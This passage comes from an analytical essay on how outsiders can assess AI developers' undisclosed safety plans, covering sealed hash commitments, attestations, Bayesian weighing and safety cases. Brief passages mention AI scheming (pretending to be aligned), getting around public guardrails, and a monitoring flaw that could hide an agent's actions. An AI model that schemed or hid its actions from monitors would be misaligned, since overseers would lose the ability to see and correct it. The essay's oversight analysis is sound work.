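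At least 200 employees see the full report and could object to deletions. The reviewer would also have to comment publicly on whether the deletions were reasonable. The policy sets no similar rules for deletions from the roadmap, although every full-time employee can read the complete roadmap.

The August Risk Report shows that a company can reveal a lot and still leave things out. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms for 11 months. It also corrected its February estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low". A company that cared only about its image would have had good reason to hide these facts.

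But Anthropic deleted one incident from the report entirely. Anthropic had asked its own model, Claude, to compare a draft with internal documents and messages. Claude wrote that the incident was among the most informative about model alignment and that Anthropic could have published an abstract version. Anthropic published this criticism and called it fair. Claude is not an independent reviewer of Anthropic, and its review took only 24 minutes, but without the review outsiders would have had less reason to think the deletion mattered.

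Mowshowitz thought better of Anthropic after reading the report, provided the company was not silently leaving out the worst. Outsiders can't check that from the published text. The trust could have requested an outside review, but The Next Web reported that it had not.

Outsiders also shouldn't assume that a missing argument is in the deleted text. METR had additional private material for its May review and still found that the February Risk Report's section on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. The conclusion could be right anyway, but anyone who assumed that Anthropic was keeping a much better argument private would probably have been mistaken.

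A dated version history helps outsiders notice when a company weakens its rules. Anthropic's policy once set a threshold for models that could "significantly help" certain groups create novel biological or chemical weapons. On May 26, 2026, it changed the threshold to models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic said the new wording better matched the threat it was worried about. In August, it reported that its models might give such groups significant help but didn't meet the new threshold. The change may be sensible, but without the earlier version, outsiders couldn't have asked whether the models had crossed the old threshold.

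Anthropic posted marked-up comparisons for its small policy revisions in April and May 2026, but none for version 3.0, the rewrite that dropped the promise to pause. A comparison of two such different documents might have been unreadable, and both full texts are available. A short list of every commitment the company weakened or removed would have been more useful to outsiders.

The roadmap has a better record of changes. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps old goals with their target dates. It shows, for example, that the company postponed an inventory of extreme security measures from May to September 2026 and moved the resources to more general security work.

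It also preserves an alignment goal that Anthropic retired. The company had planned to check more systematically, by October 1, 2026, whether its models follow Claude's Constitution, which describes the character and values it wants them to have. On October 19 it reported that it had done much of the work but had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than intended. It had also stopped routinely running a new check on training data because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It then retired the goal while it considered which alignment goals would be most effective.

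That left a roadmap with dated goals for security, monitoring and policy, but none for alignment beyond a promise to keep the public Constitution up to date. Outsiders should therefore be less confident that Anthropic was following a detailed private plan for aligning superintelligence, because a company with such a plan would probably have found it easier to choose the next goal.

### Sealing a claim in 1676

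A developer that can't yet publish part of its plan can still make that part hard to rewrite later. Scientists did this long before computers. In 1676 Robert Hooke published the letters "ceiiinosssttuu" and said they contained his theory of springs. Two years later he rearranged them into a Latin sentence, *ut tensio, sic vis*, meaning "as the extension, so the force". (Printers then treated u and v as the same letter.) Anyone with the earlier book could check that the letters matched, so Hooke could prove he had known the law in 1676 without having revealed it to competitors.

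Anagrams are imperfect because the same letters can form more than one sentence. When Galileo sent out an anagram about Saturn in 1610, Johannes Kepler rearranged it into a message about two moons of Mars. Hooke's book also contained an anagram about the best shape for an arch. The solution appeared only in 1705, after his death.

### How a hash commitment works

A hash commitment is the modern version. A developer could make one in four steps:

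1. It adds a long random string to the plan.
2. It runs the plan and the string through SHA-256, a public procedure that turns any file into a code of 64 characters.
3. It publishes the code somewhere that fixes the date and that it can't edit later, such as a printed newspaper.
4. When it opens the commitment, it releases the plan and the string. Anybody can run SHA-256 on them and check that the result matches the published code.

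Even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different code. The SHA-256 code for "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the code for "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody is publicly known to have found two different files with the same SHA-256 code, so a developer couldn't realistically write a new plan that matches an old code.

The random string stops outsiders from confirming a guess at the sealed text. If the text were sealed without it and read "We will stop if the monitors catch fewer than 90% of attempts", an outsider who had guessed everything but the number could compute the code for every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matched.

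A developer can also seal each part of a plan separately, using a different random string for each. If people later dispute whether it should have stopped, it could then reveal its stopping conditions while keeping its training methods sealed.

When the developer opens a commitment, outsiders learn that the document existed by the date its code was published and hasn't changed since. They don't learn whether the plan is any good or whether the company followed it. Before then, they can't even tell whether there is a plan, because the code for a shopping list looks just like the code for an excellent safety plan. A developer with no plan could publish a code in a minute, so a sealed plan is still cheap talk until the developer has to open it.

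Sealing is more useful when an independent reader also reads the plan. The reader could confirm that the plan they read produces the published code, so the developer couldn't show them one plan and later claim to have followed another. Anthropic could do this with its roadmap. It mentions deletions on the roadmap's public page but gives no code for the complete text.

Outsiders can keep similar records of public documents. ConductAtlas (2026), an online archive, gave dated 64-character codes to two versions of OpenAI's Safety Standards page, from August and September. It also recorded that several links to model reports had disappeared and a "Load more" button had appeared. OpenAI may have moved the links behind the button, so a changed code is only a reason to check the page.

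### Sealing several plans, or never opening one

A dishonest developer could seal several plans and later open only the one that makes it look best. One plan might require a pause after a certain test result, and another might allow training to continue. Whatever the developer did, it could then produce a plan that it appeared to have followed. Eight sealed plans would be enough to cover every combination of answers to three yes-or-no questions.

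Outsiders can prevent this by crediting only a code that the developer publicly identified in advance as the one for its current plan. Each new version should also contain the previous version's code, so that the developer can't quietly drop a version.

A developer that never opens its plan is harder to deal with. It could say that the contents are still too sensitive, or that it has lost the random string. A custodian, such as a law firm or university, could solve this by holding the plan and the string, checking at the start that they produce the published code, and releasing them on a fixed date whether or not the developer still agrees.

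A single custodian could leak the plan early or refuse to open it, so a developer might encrypt the plan and divide the key among five custodians so that any three could open it. If each custodian independently has a 10% chance of leaking its share, the chance that at least three leak is a little under 1%. The chance that at least three fail to cooperate on the opening date is the same if each independently has a 10% chance of failing.

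Replacing the custodians with a mathematical puzzle designed to take a set time to solve is riskier. In 1999, the cryptographer Ron Rivest published a puzzle that he expected to take about 35 years. A programmer solved it in 2019, after roughly three and a half years of computing. A developer that expects AI to speed up research should be especially reluctant to rely on such a puzzle.

The opening date is also hard to choose, because an early date could give away useful methods, while a late one might come after the decisions the plan was supposed to govern. Different parts could therefore have different dates. The custodian might release the stopping conditions after each large training run but hold the methods for three years. If a passage was still dangerous on its opening date, an independent panel could postpone that passage and release the rest.

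A fixed opening date also makes it possible to punish bluffing. A stake deters a bluffer only if somebody is likely to detect the bluff, and nobody can tell that a sealed document is blank if it is never opened. If the custodian must open it next year, the developer would have to seal something that at least looks like a plan, and outsiders could compare it with what the company had done in the meantime.

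### Proving that a check ran

Cryptography can also prove that a developer carried out a particular step. Some AI agents use guardrails, programs that check their actions or responses, but a user normally can't tell whether a company runs the guardrail it advertises. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system for checking this in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. The system runs the agent and guardrail in an isolated part of a computer, which produces a signed statement containing a hash of the guardrail program. The user can check the statement without seeing the company's private agent.

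The researchers tested the system by altering the guardrail's code, the signed statement or the agent's response, and the checks detected every change. The system made responses about a third slower and required a computer that cost about 18 times as much to run, though still only 19 cents an hour.

But the guardrails made many mistakes. One of them, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in the tests. A user could therefore receive a harmful response along with a valid proof that the guardrail had checked it. A malicious developer could also study the guardrail, which has to be public, and learn how to get around it. Jin, Duan and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising such a proof as proof of safety.

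The same limit would apply to a safety plan. A developer might seal a plan that includes a stopping test and later prove that it ran exactly that test before continuing. The proof would be good evidence that the developer followed the plan, but it would be just as valid if the test missed half of all sabotage attempts. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reach a similar conclusion about tests that countries might run on each other's models. Even if engineers can guarantee that a test is secure and examines the right model, many important properties may remain impossible to verify because the science of testing AI is still at an early stage.

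## How an outsider should combine the evidence and act on it

An outsider judging a private safety plan may have the developer's own claim, a report by an independent reader, some remarks by current and former staff, and several years of company conduct. The outsider can use Bayes' rule to combine these into a single probability that the claim is true. How high that probability must be before the outsider relies on the plan depends on what would happen if the claim were false.

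### From evidence to a probability

The outsider should first identify which of the five propositions their decision depends on. A journalist who asks whether a company has thought about superintelligence may need only the first two, while someone who wants to stop worrying needs all five.

The outsider then needs a prior, the probability before weighing the evidence. Mowshowitz would set it low. In *Being Against Handoverism*, from December 2026, he wrote that among AI companies "The Plan is No Plan", because they mostly hope to figure something out with the help of wiser AIs. Two weeks earlier, in *AI #195*, he invited any company with a better plan to tell him about it. An outsider who finds him persuasive should start well below the 20% in the earlier examples. But an outsider who chose a low prior because of Hubinger's remark about Anthropic shouldn't count that remark again as evidence.

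The outsider then assigns each new piece of evidence a likelihood ratio for the proposition in question. News that evaluators have access to a company should get a ratio close to 1 until they report what they found. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) makes this point in its title.

Several pieces of evidence from one source should count for less than the same number from independent sources. OpenAI cited pauses in training as a sign of caution in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), and described its September pause again twelve days later in *People must remain in control of the future*. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* then reported on the second essay. An outsider who treated these as three separate pieces of evidence would count much the same conduct three times.

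The likelihood ratio for a second piece of evidence should be calculated given what the outsider already knows from the first. Suppose one reader's confirmation of a plan has a ratio of 8, which raises a 25% probability to 73%. Confirmation from a second reader who worked independently would also have a ratio of 8, and would raise the probability to 96%. But if the second reader relied on the first one's notes, and would agree 95% of the time if there was a plan and 80% of the time if there wasn't, the ratio would be only about 1.2 and the probability would rise only to 76%.

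### An attested plan in numbers

In the earlier example, a bare claim raised the probability of a plan covering superintelligence from 20% to 25%, because many developers without one would make the same claim. Now suppose an independent reader publicly confirms the plan. All the numbers that follow are again illustrative. The attestation would appear with probability 0.8 if the plan exists and 0.1 if it doesn't, since a reader might mistake a thin document for an end-to-end plan. The odds become:

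1:3 × 0.8/0.1 = 8:3, or about 73%

The outsider still needs the other three propositions. Suppose there is a 0.6 chance that the leadership has adopted the plan if it exists, a 0.3 chance that it would work if they have adopted it, and a 0.6 chance that the company would follow it if it would work. The chance that everything holds is:

0.73 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.08, or about 8%

Before the attestation, the outsider's probability that there was a plan anyone could count on was 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.6, or just under 3%. The attestation nearly tripled that probability, but the odds are still about 12 to 1 against.

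People can reasonably dispute all of these inputs. On adoption, the large companies at least have bodies that could consider a plan. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a LessWrong comparison of published documents, lists the boards, councils and advisory groups that review serious safety questions at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

The evidence on whether a company would follow its plan is mixed. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models had reached the danger levels in the company's own framework. But OpenAI paused training in September, and Anthropic announced on November 30 that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Business Standard reported that Anthropic's delay was not a response to any incident, which makes it somewhat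 better evidence of restraint than a pause after an escape. Neither company has yet had to stop for a year while a rival caught up.

The table shows how the 8% changes when one input changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | Chance that all five propositions are true |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| The outsider's prior was 50% instead of 20% | 10% |
| A lenient reader would confirm a missing plan 40% of the time | 4% |
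| The plan certainly exists | 11% |
| The leadership has certainly adopted it | 13% |
| The company would certainly follow it | 13% |
| The chance that it would work is 0.05 | 1% |
| The chance that it would work is 0.8 | 21% |

Whether the plan would work matters most here. Doubling any of the four probabilities would double the result, but the first is already 0.73 and can't rise much further, while the chance that the plan would work is only 0.3. Experts also disagree most about that chance, and an attestation that the plan exists doesn't affect it.

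More proof that a plan exists is therefore of little use to an outsider who is already fairly sure it does. If a competent reader praised the plan's soundness, the ratio of 2.3 from the earlier example would raise the 0.3 to 0.5 and the final result to 13%. Complete certainty that the leadership had adopted the plan would raise the result by the same amount. Publishing the plan's main assumptions could help more, because many experts could then test them.

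### When 8% is enough

Let G be what an outsider gains by relying on a true claim, and L what the outsider loses by relying on a false one, both compared with not relying on it. If p is the probability that the claim is true, relying on it is worthwhile when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which means:

p > L/(L + G)

If the loss L is nine times the gain G, the claim must be at least 90% likely to be true to justify relying on it. An outsider who thinks the claim is 8% likely to be true should rely on it only if the gain is at least about 12 times the loss.

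A regulator faces something like the first case. Suppose a developer asks to be excused from a limit on training because it has a private plan. An exemption would bring useful technology sooner if the plan is real but could lead to a catastrophe if it isn't, so the loss may be far more than nine times the gain. The attestation doesn't affect the decision, since 3% and 8% are both well below 90%. Even if the regulator were certain that the plan existed and that the company had adopted it and would follow it, the probability would be only 30%, which is the chance that the plan would work.

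Instead of simply trusting or ignoring the company, the regulator can demand the plan, grant a short exemption that it can withdraw, or go to court for internal records. In California's suit against OpenAI, Attorney General Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. If he proves this, outsiders will learn much more about how OpenAI's controls work in practice than they did from its assurances.

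An investor may need less to be true of the plan. Suppose a fund would pay an extra $10 million for shares in a company whose leadership had adopted a plan, because it expects such a company to have less trouble with regulators. It would make $30 million if the leadership had adopted one and lose the $10 million if not, so the purchase is worthwhile if the chance of adoption is above 25%. The fund doesn't need the plan to work or the company to follow it to the end. The chance that the plan exists and the leadership has adopted it is 15% before the attestation and 44% afterward, so the attestation changes the fund's decision.

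A fund that buys shares in an AI company can lose only its own money, while a failed safety plan could hurt everyone, so outsiders shouldn't treat the fund's purchase as a sign that the company is safe. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its initial public offering on November 19, 2026. The day before, the Center for AI Safety, which publishes the newsletter, had led a public statement about the risks Anthropic was taking. The statement had more than 1,000 signatories by November 24. The investors may have disagreed with it, or they may have thought the shares would do well even if it was right.

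A job applicant might care mostly about whether the company has a plan and acts on it. If the harm of working for a company that doesn't is twice the benefit of working for one that does, the chance that the company does must be above 67% to justify taking the job on that basis. With the numbers above, the chance that the plan exists, has the leadership's approval and would be followed is 0.73 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 26%. The plan is therefore not a good enough reason to take the job, but the applicant can ask to read it under a nondisclosure agreement before accepting.

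Former employees can also provide evidence. David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw safety reports for 12 model launches, quit in 2026. CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* quotes him as writing that the company "is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". OpenAI responded that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

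An applicant who hopes to speak up from inside should also ask how the company treats people who do. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI denies that it fired the researchers in October for raising concerns, and says it has never dismissed anyone for doing so. The plan hardly matters, though, to an applicant who wants to join because the company lacks a plan and could use help writing one.

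A grant-maker is the most likely of the four to find 8% sufficient. Suppose a $1 million grant would train people to carry out the plan, and would produce a net gain of $20 million if all five propositions were true and no benefit otherwise. The grant is then worth making if the probability that all five are true is above about 5%. The attestation raises that probability from below this threshold to 8%, which gives the grant an expected net value of about $0.7 million.

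But the same money might do more good elsewhere. *AI 2040*, by Thomas Larsen, Ryan Greenblatt, Daniel Kokotajlo and others, is a public plan in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public. Its supplements cover its assumptions and how countries would verify compliance. The plan may be politically unrealistic, but a grant-maker can pay critics to look for its mistakes, and anyone can read what they find. Funding those critics is the better grant if it would bring a net benefit of more than $0.7 million per million spent.

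### Who should have to prove it

Some people would reject most of this arithmetic. They think the developer bears the whole burden of proof and should have to show that its system is acceptably safe before going ahead. This is how safety cases work in nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) found growing interest in them among academics, governments and AI developers, but little clarity about what one for frontier AI would look like. On this view, outsiders should give an unseen plan no weight until the developer has defended it to somebody with the power to refuse approval.

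Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue for a similar approach in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They reviewed frameworks that five companies had published by March 2025 and found that none included a process for estimating the probability of catastrophe, whereas NASA often publishes its estimates of catastrophic failure and the levels at which it would stop. The paper asks companies that think the risk is acceptable to explain how they reached that conclusion. It also addresses the objection that critics would only say the numbers were wrong, replying that the purpose of publishing them is partly to allow such criticism.

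They also believe the gaps in the public frameworks reflect real gaps in the companies' plans. As with stopping conditions, that inference is strongest for things the companies could easily publish, such as the level of risk they consider acceptable.

OpenAI has accepted part of the principle. In *People must remain in control of the future*, it proposed that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, it said structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Each document would cover one training run and be approved by OpenAI's own leaders, so OpenAI would not yet have to prove safety to an outsider.

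The opposing view is that private claims deserve weight in proportion to the speaker's record and incentives. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reasons this way to defend AI leaders who warn that AI could be catastrophic. He points out that they gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts with no company to promote are just as worried. So a desire to sell products doesn't explain the warnings very well. Claims about undisclosed plans fare worse on this test, because developers usually make them after they have something to sell. A founder who had described the same approach years before starting a company would deserve more credit.

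Judging a record can be hard even when most of it is public. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz describes an exchange in which the critic Nathan Calvin listed reasons to doubt Anthropic, including its dropped promise to pause and a draft federal bill that would override parts of state law. Dario Amodei answered with decisions that had lost the company money or goodwill, such as delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agreed that the losses were substantial, though he thought other considerations had compelled several of the decisions.

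In the worked example, this disagreement mainly affects the chance that the company would follow its plan. Someone persuaded by Amodei might raise it from 0.6 to 0.75, which would make the final result 10%. Someone persuaded by Calvin might lower it to 0.4, which would make the final result 5%. Neither result would justify a regulator's trust, because even an excellent record is poor evidence that an untested plan for superintelligence would work.

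The two views therefore recommend the same thing when a mistake would be disastrous, because the formula then sets such a high bar that the developer has to supply nearly all the evidence. They differ over smaller or reversible decisions, such as a grant or a short deadline extension, where ignoring a good record would waste useful information.

### If nobody can make the case

Companies may be unable to meet the standard set by the first view. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, Greenblatt (2025) put their chance of doing so at less than 20% if, within four years, they built AI that outperforms top human experts. He used the term "high-assurance safety case" for an auditable argument that the existential risk from a company is very low, perhaps below 0.25% over the company's lifetime.

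One of his reasons was that a company would probably have to protect its models from the most determined operations of the most capable states, which he thought no AI company was likely to manage in time. Another was scheming, in which an AI pretends to be aligned while working toward other goals. He imagined that even unusually favorable evidence might lower his probability of scheming only to around 3%. The company would then need a further argument with a likelihood ratio of about 13 to lower it to 0.25%.

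Greenblatt also expected companies to continue without a safety case, because waiting for one could take years and end their chances of competing. He wasn't sure they would be wrong to continue. A more careful company that stopped alone would lose the chance to use its AI to reduce the dangers from less careful companies.

OpenAI has since adopted what it calls safety cases, but it admits that rigorous ones are still an aspiration, which fits his prediction. The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks rather than years. But his remark that companies showed little interest in coordinating is out of date, since the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have now called for it.

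If Greenblatt is right, demanding high assurance can't help outsiders tell good developers from bad ones, because all of them would fail. Developers will probably ignore a voluntary demand, and a legally enforced one amounts to a ban until the science improves. Collman and colleagues might welcome a ban, since they think building superintelligence with current knowledge would most likely end in disaster. On that view, developers who can't prove safety should stop rather than be asked for less proof. But one company stopping alone would not remove the danger, so the demand needs to bind its rivals too.

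Until such a rule exists, outsiders can learn more from questions that different developers would answer differently. A regulator might ask each company for its own estimate of the risk, the evidence behind it and the result that would make the company stop. If a company estimates a 5% chance of disaster, legislators need to know that, even though the estimate is not a safety case.

### Would this punish honest secrecy?

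A developer might have a good plan that really is too dangerous to publish. Outsiders who demand proof may treat that developer no better than one with no plan, and may also tempt it to reveal something harmful.

An attestation can avoid most of this, because someone who has read the plan can confirm that it exists, covers superintelligence and has the board's approval without describing its methods. Anthropic gives a similar reason for its arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators examine the material and report their conclusions.

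A pilot review at OpenAI shows how little such a report needs to reveal. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to work at OpenAI's premises for three weeks, using its devices. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. Outsiders learned less than they could have, because the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted and hadn't verified its repairs.

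Checking whether a company follows its plan requires more access than reading the plan does. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures and norms as much as on the model. A reader who studies those procedures and norms will see more secrets and could leak more, so the objection is stronger for the last proposition than for the first three.

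A few honest developers may still have secrets they can't show anyone, and outsiders would sometimes be wrong to refuse them. The decision rule already accounts for this through G, the gain an outsider gives up by not relying on a true claim. When L, the loss from relying on a false claim, is nine times G, even a regulator who sympathizes with such a developer should refuse unless at least nine in ten similar claims are true.

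### Would developers learn to fake the signals?

Once outsiders reward attestations, developers will have more reason to look for lenient readers. With the lenient reader in the table, the likelihood ratio falls from 8 to 2, and the probability that the plan exists falls from 73% to 40%. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI can often approve each member of an assessment team and choose which staff the team speaks to. Those powers may have innocent uses, but they would also help a company that wanted an easy review.

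Some imitation would be welcome. If a company writes a detailed plan, has its board adopt it and stops training when the plan requires, outsiders needn't care that it only wanted a good reputation. But a company could copy the paperwork and leave out the difficult parts. Safety cases are vulnerable to this because researchers write them to argue that a system is safe, which can discourage them from looking for reasons to think it isn't. 卜淑情 reports a partial remedy in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a different team member must write a dissenting assessment, the training team must respond to it, and each senior reviewer can veto the run.

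Companies could also fake restraint by announcing delays they needed anyway. Anthropic's six-week delay would be better evidence if METR confirmed that the company had the chips, data and staff to start on time. The same applies to the 14-day wait Anthropic introduced before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, because outsiders can't see whether its researchers would otherwise have used the model during that time.

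Outsiders should revise their likelihood ratios as developers learn what earns credit. They can also make faking harder by letting the reader choose some questions on the spot. A company without a plan could prepare a good answer about its stopping conditions, but it would have more trouble producing the two years of emails and arguments that a real plan would have generated.
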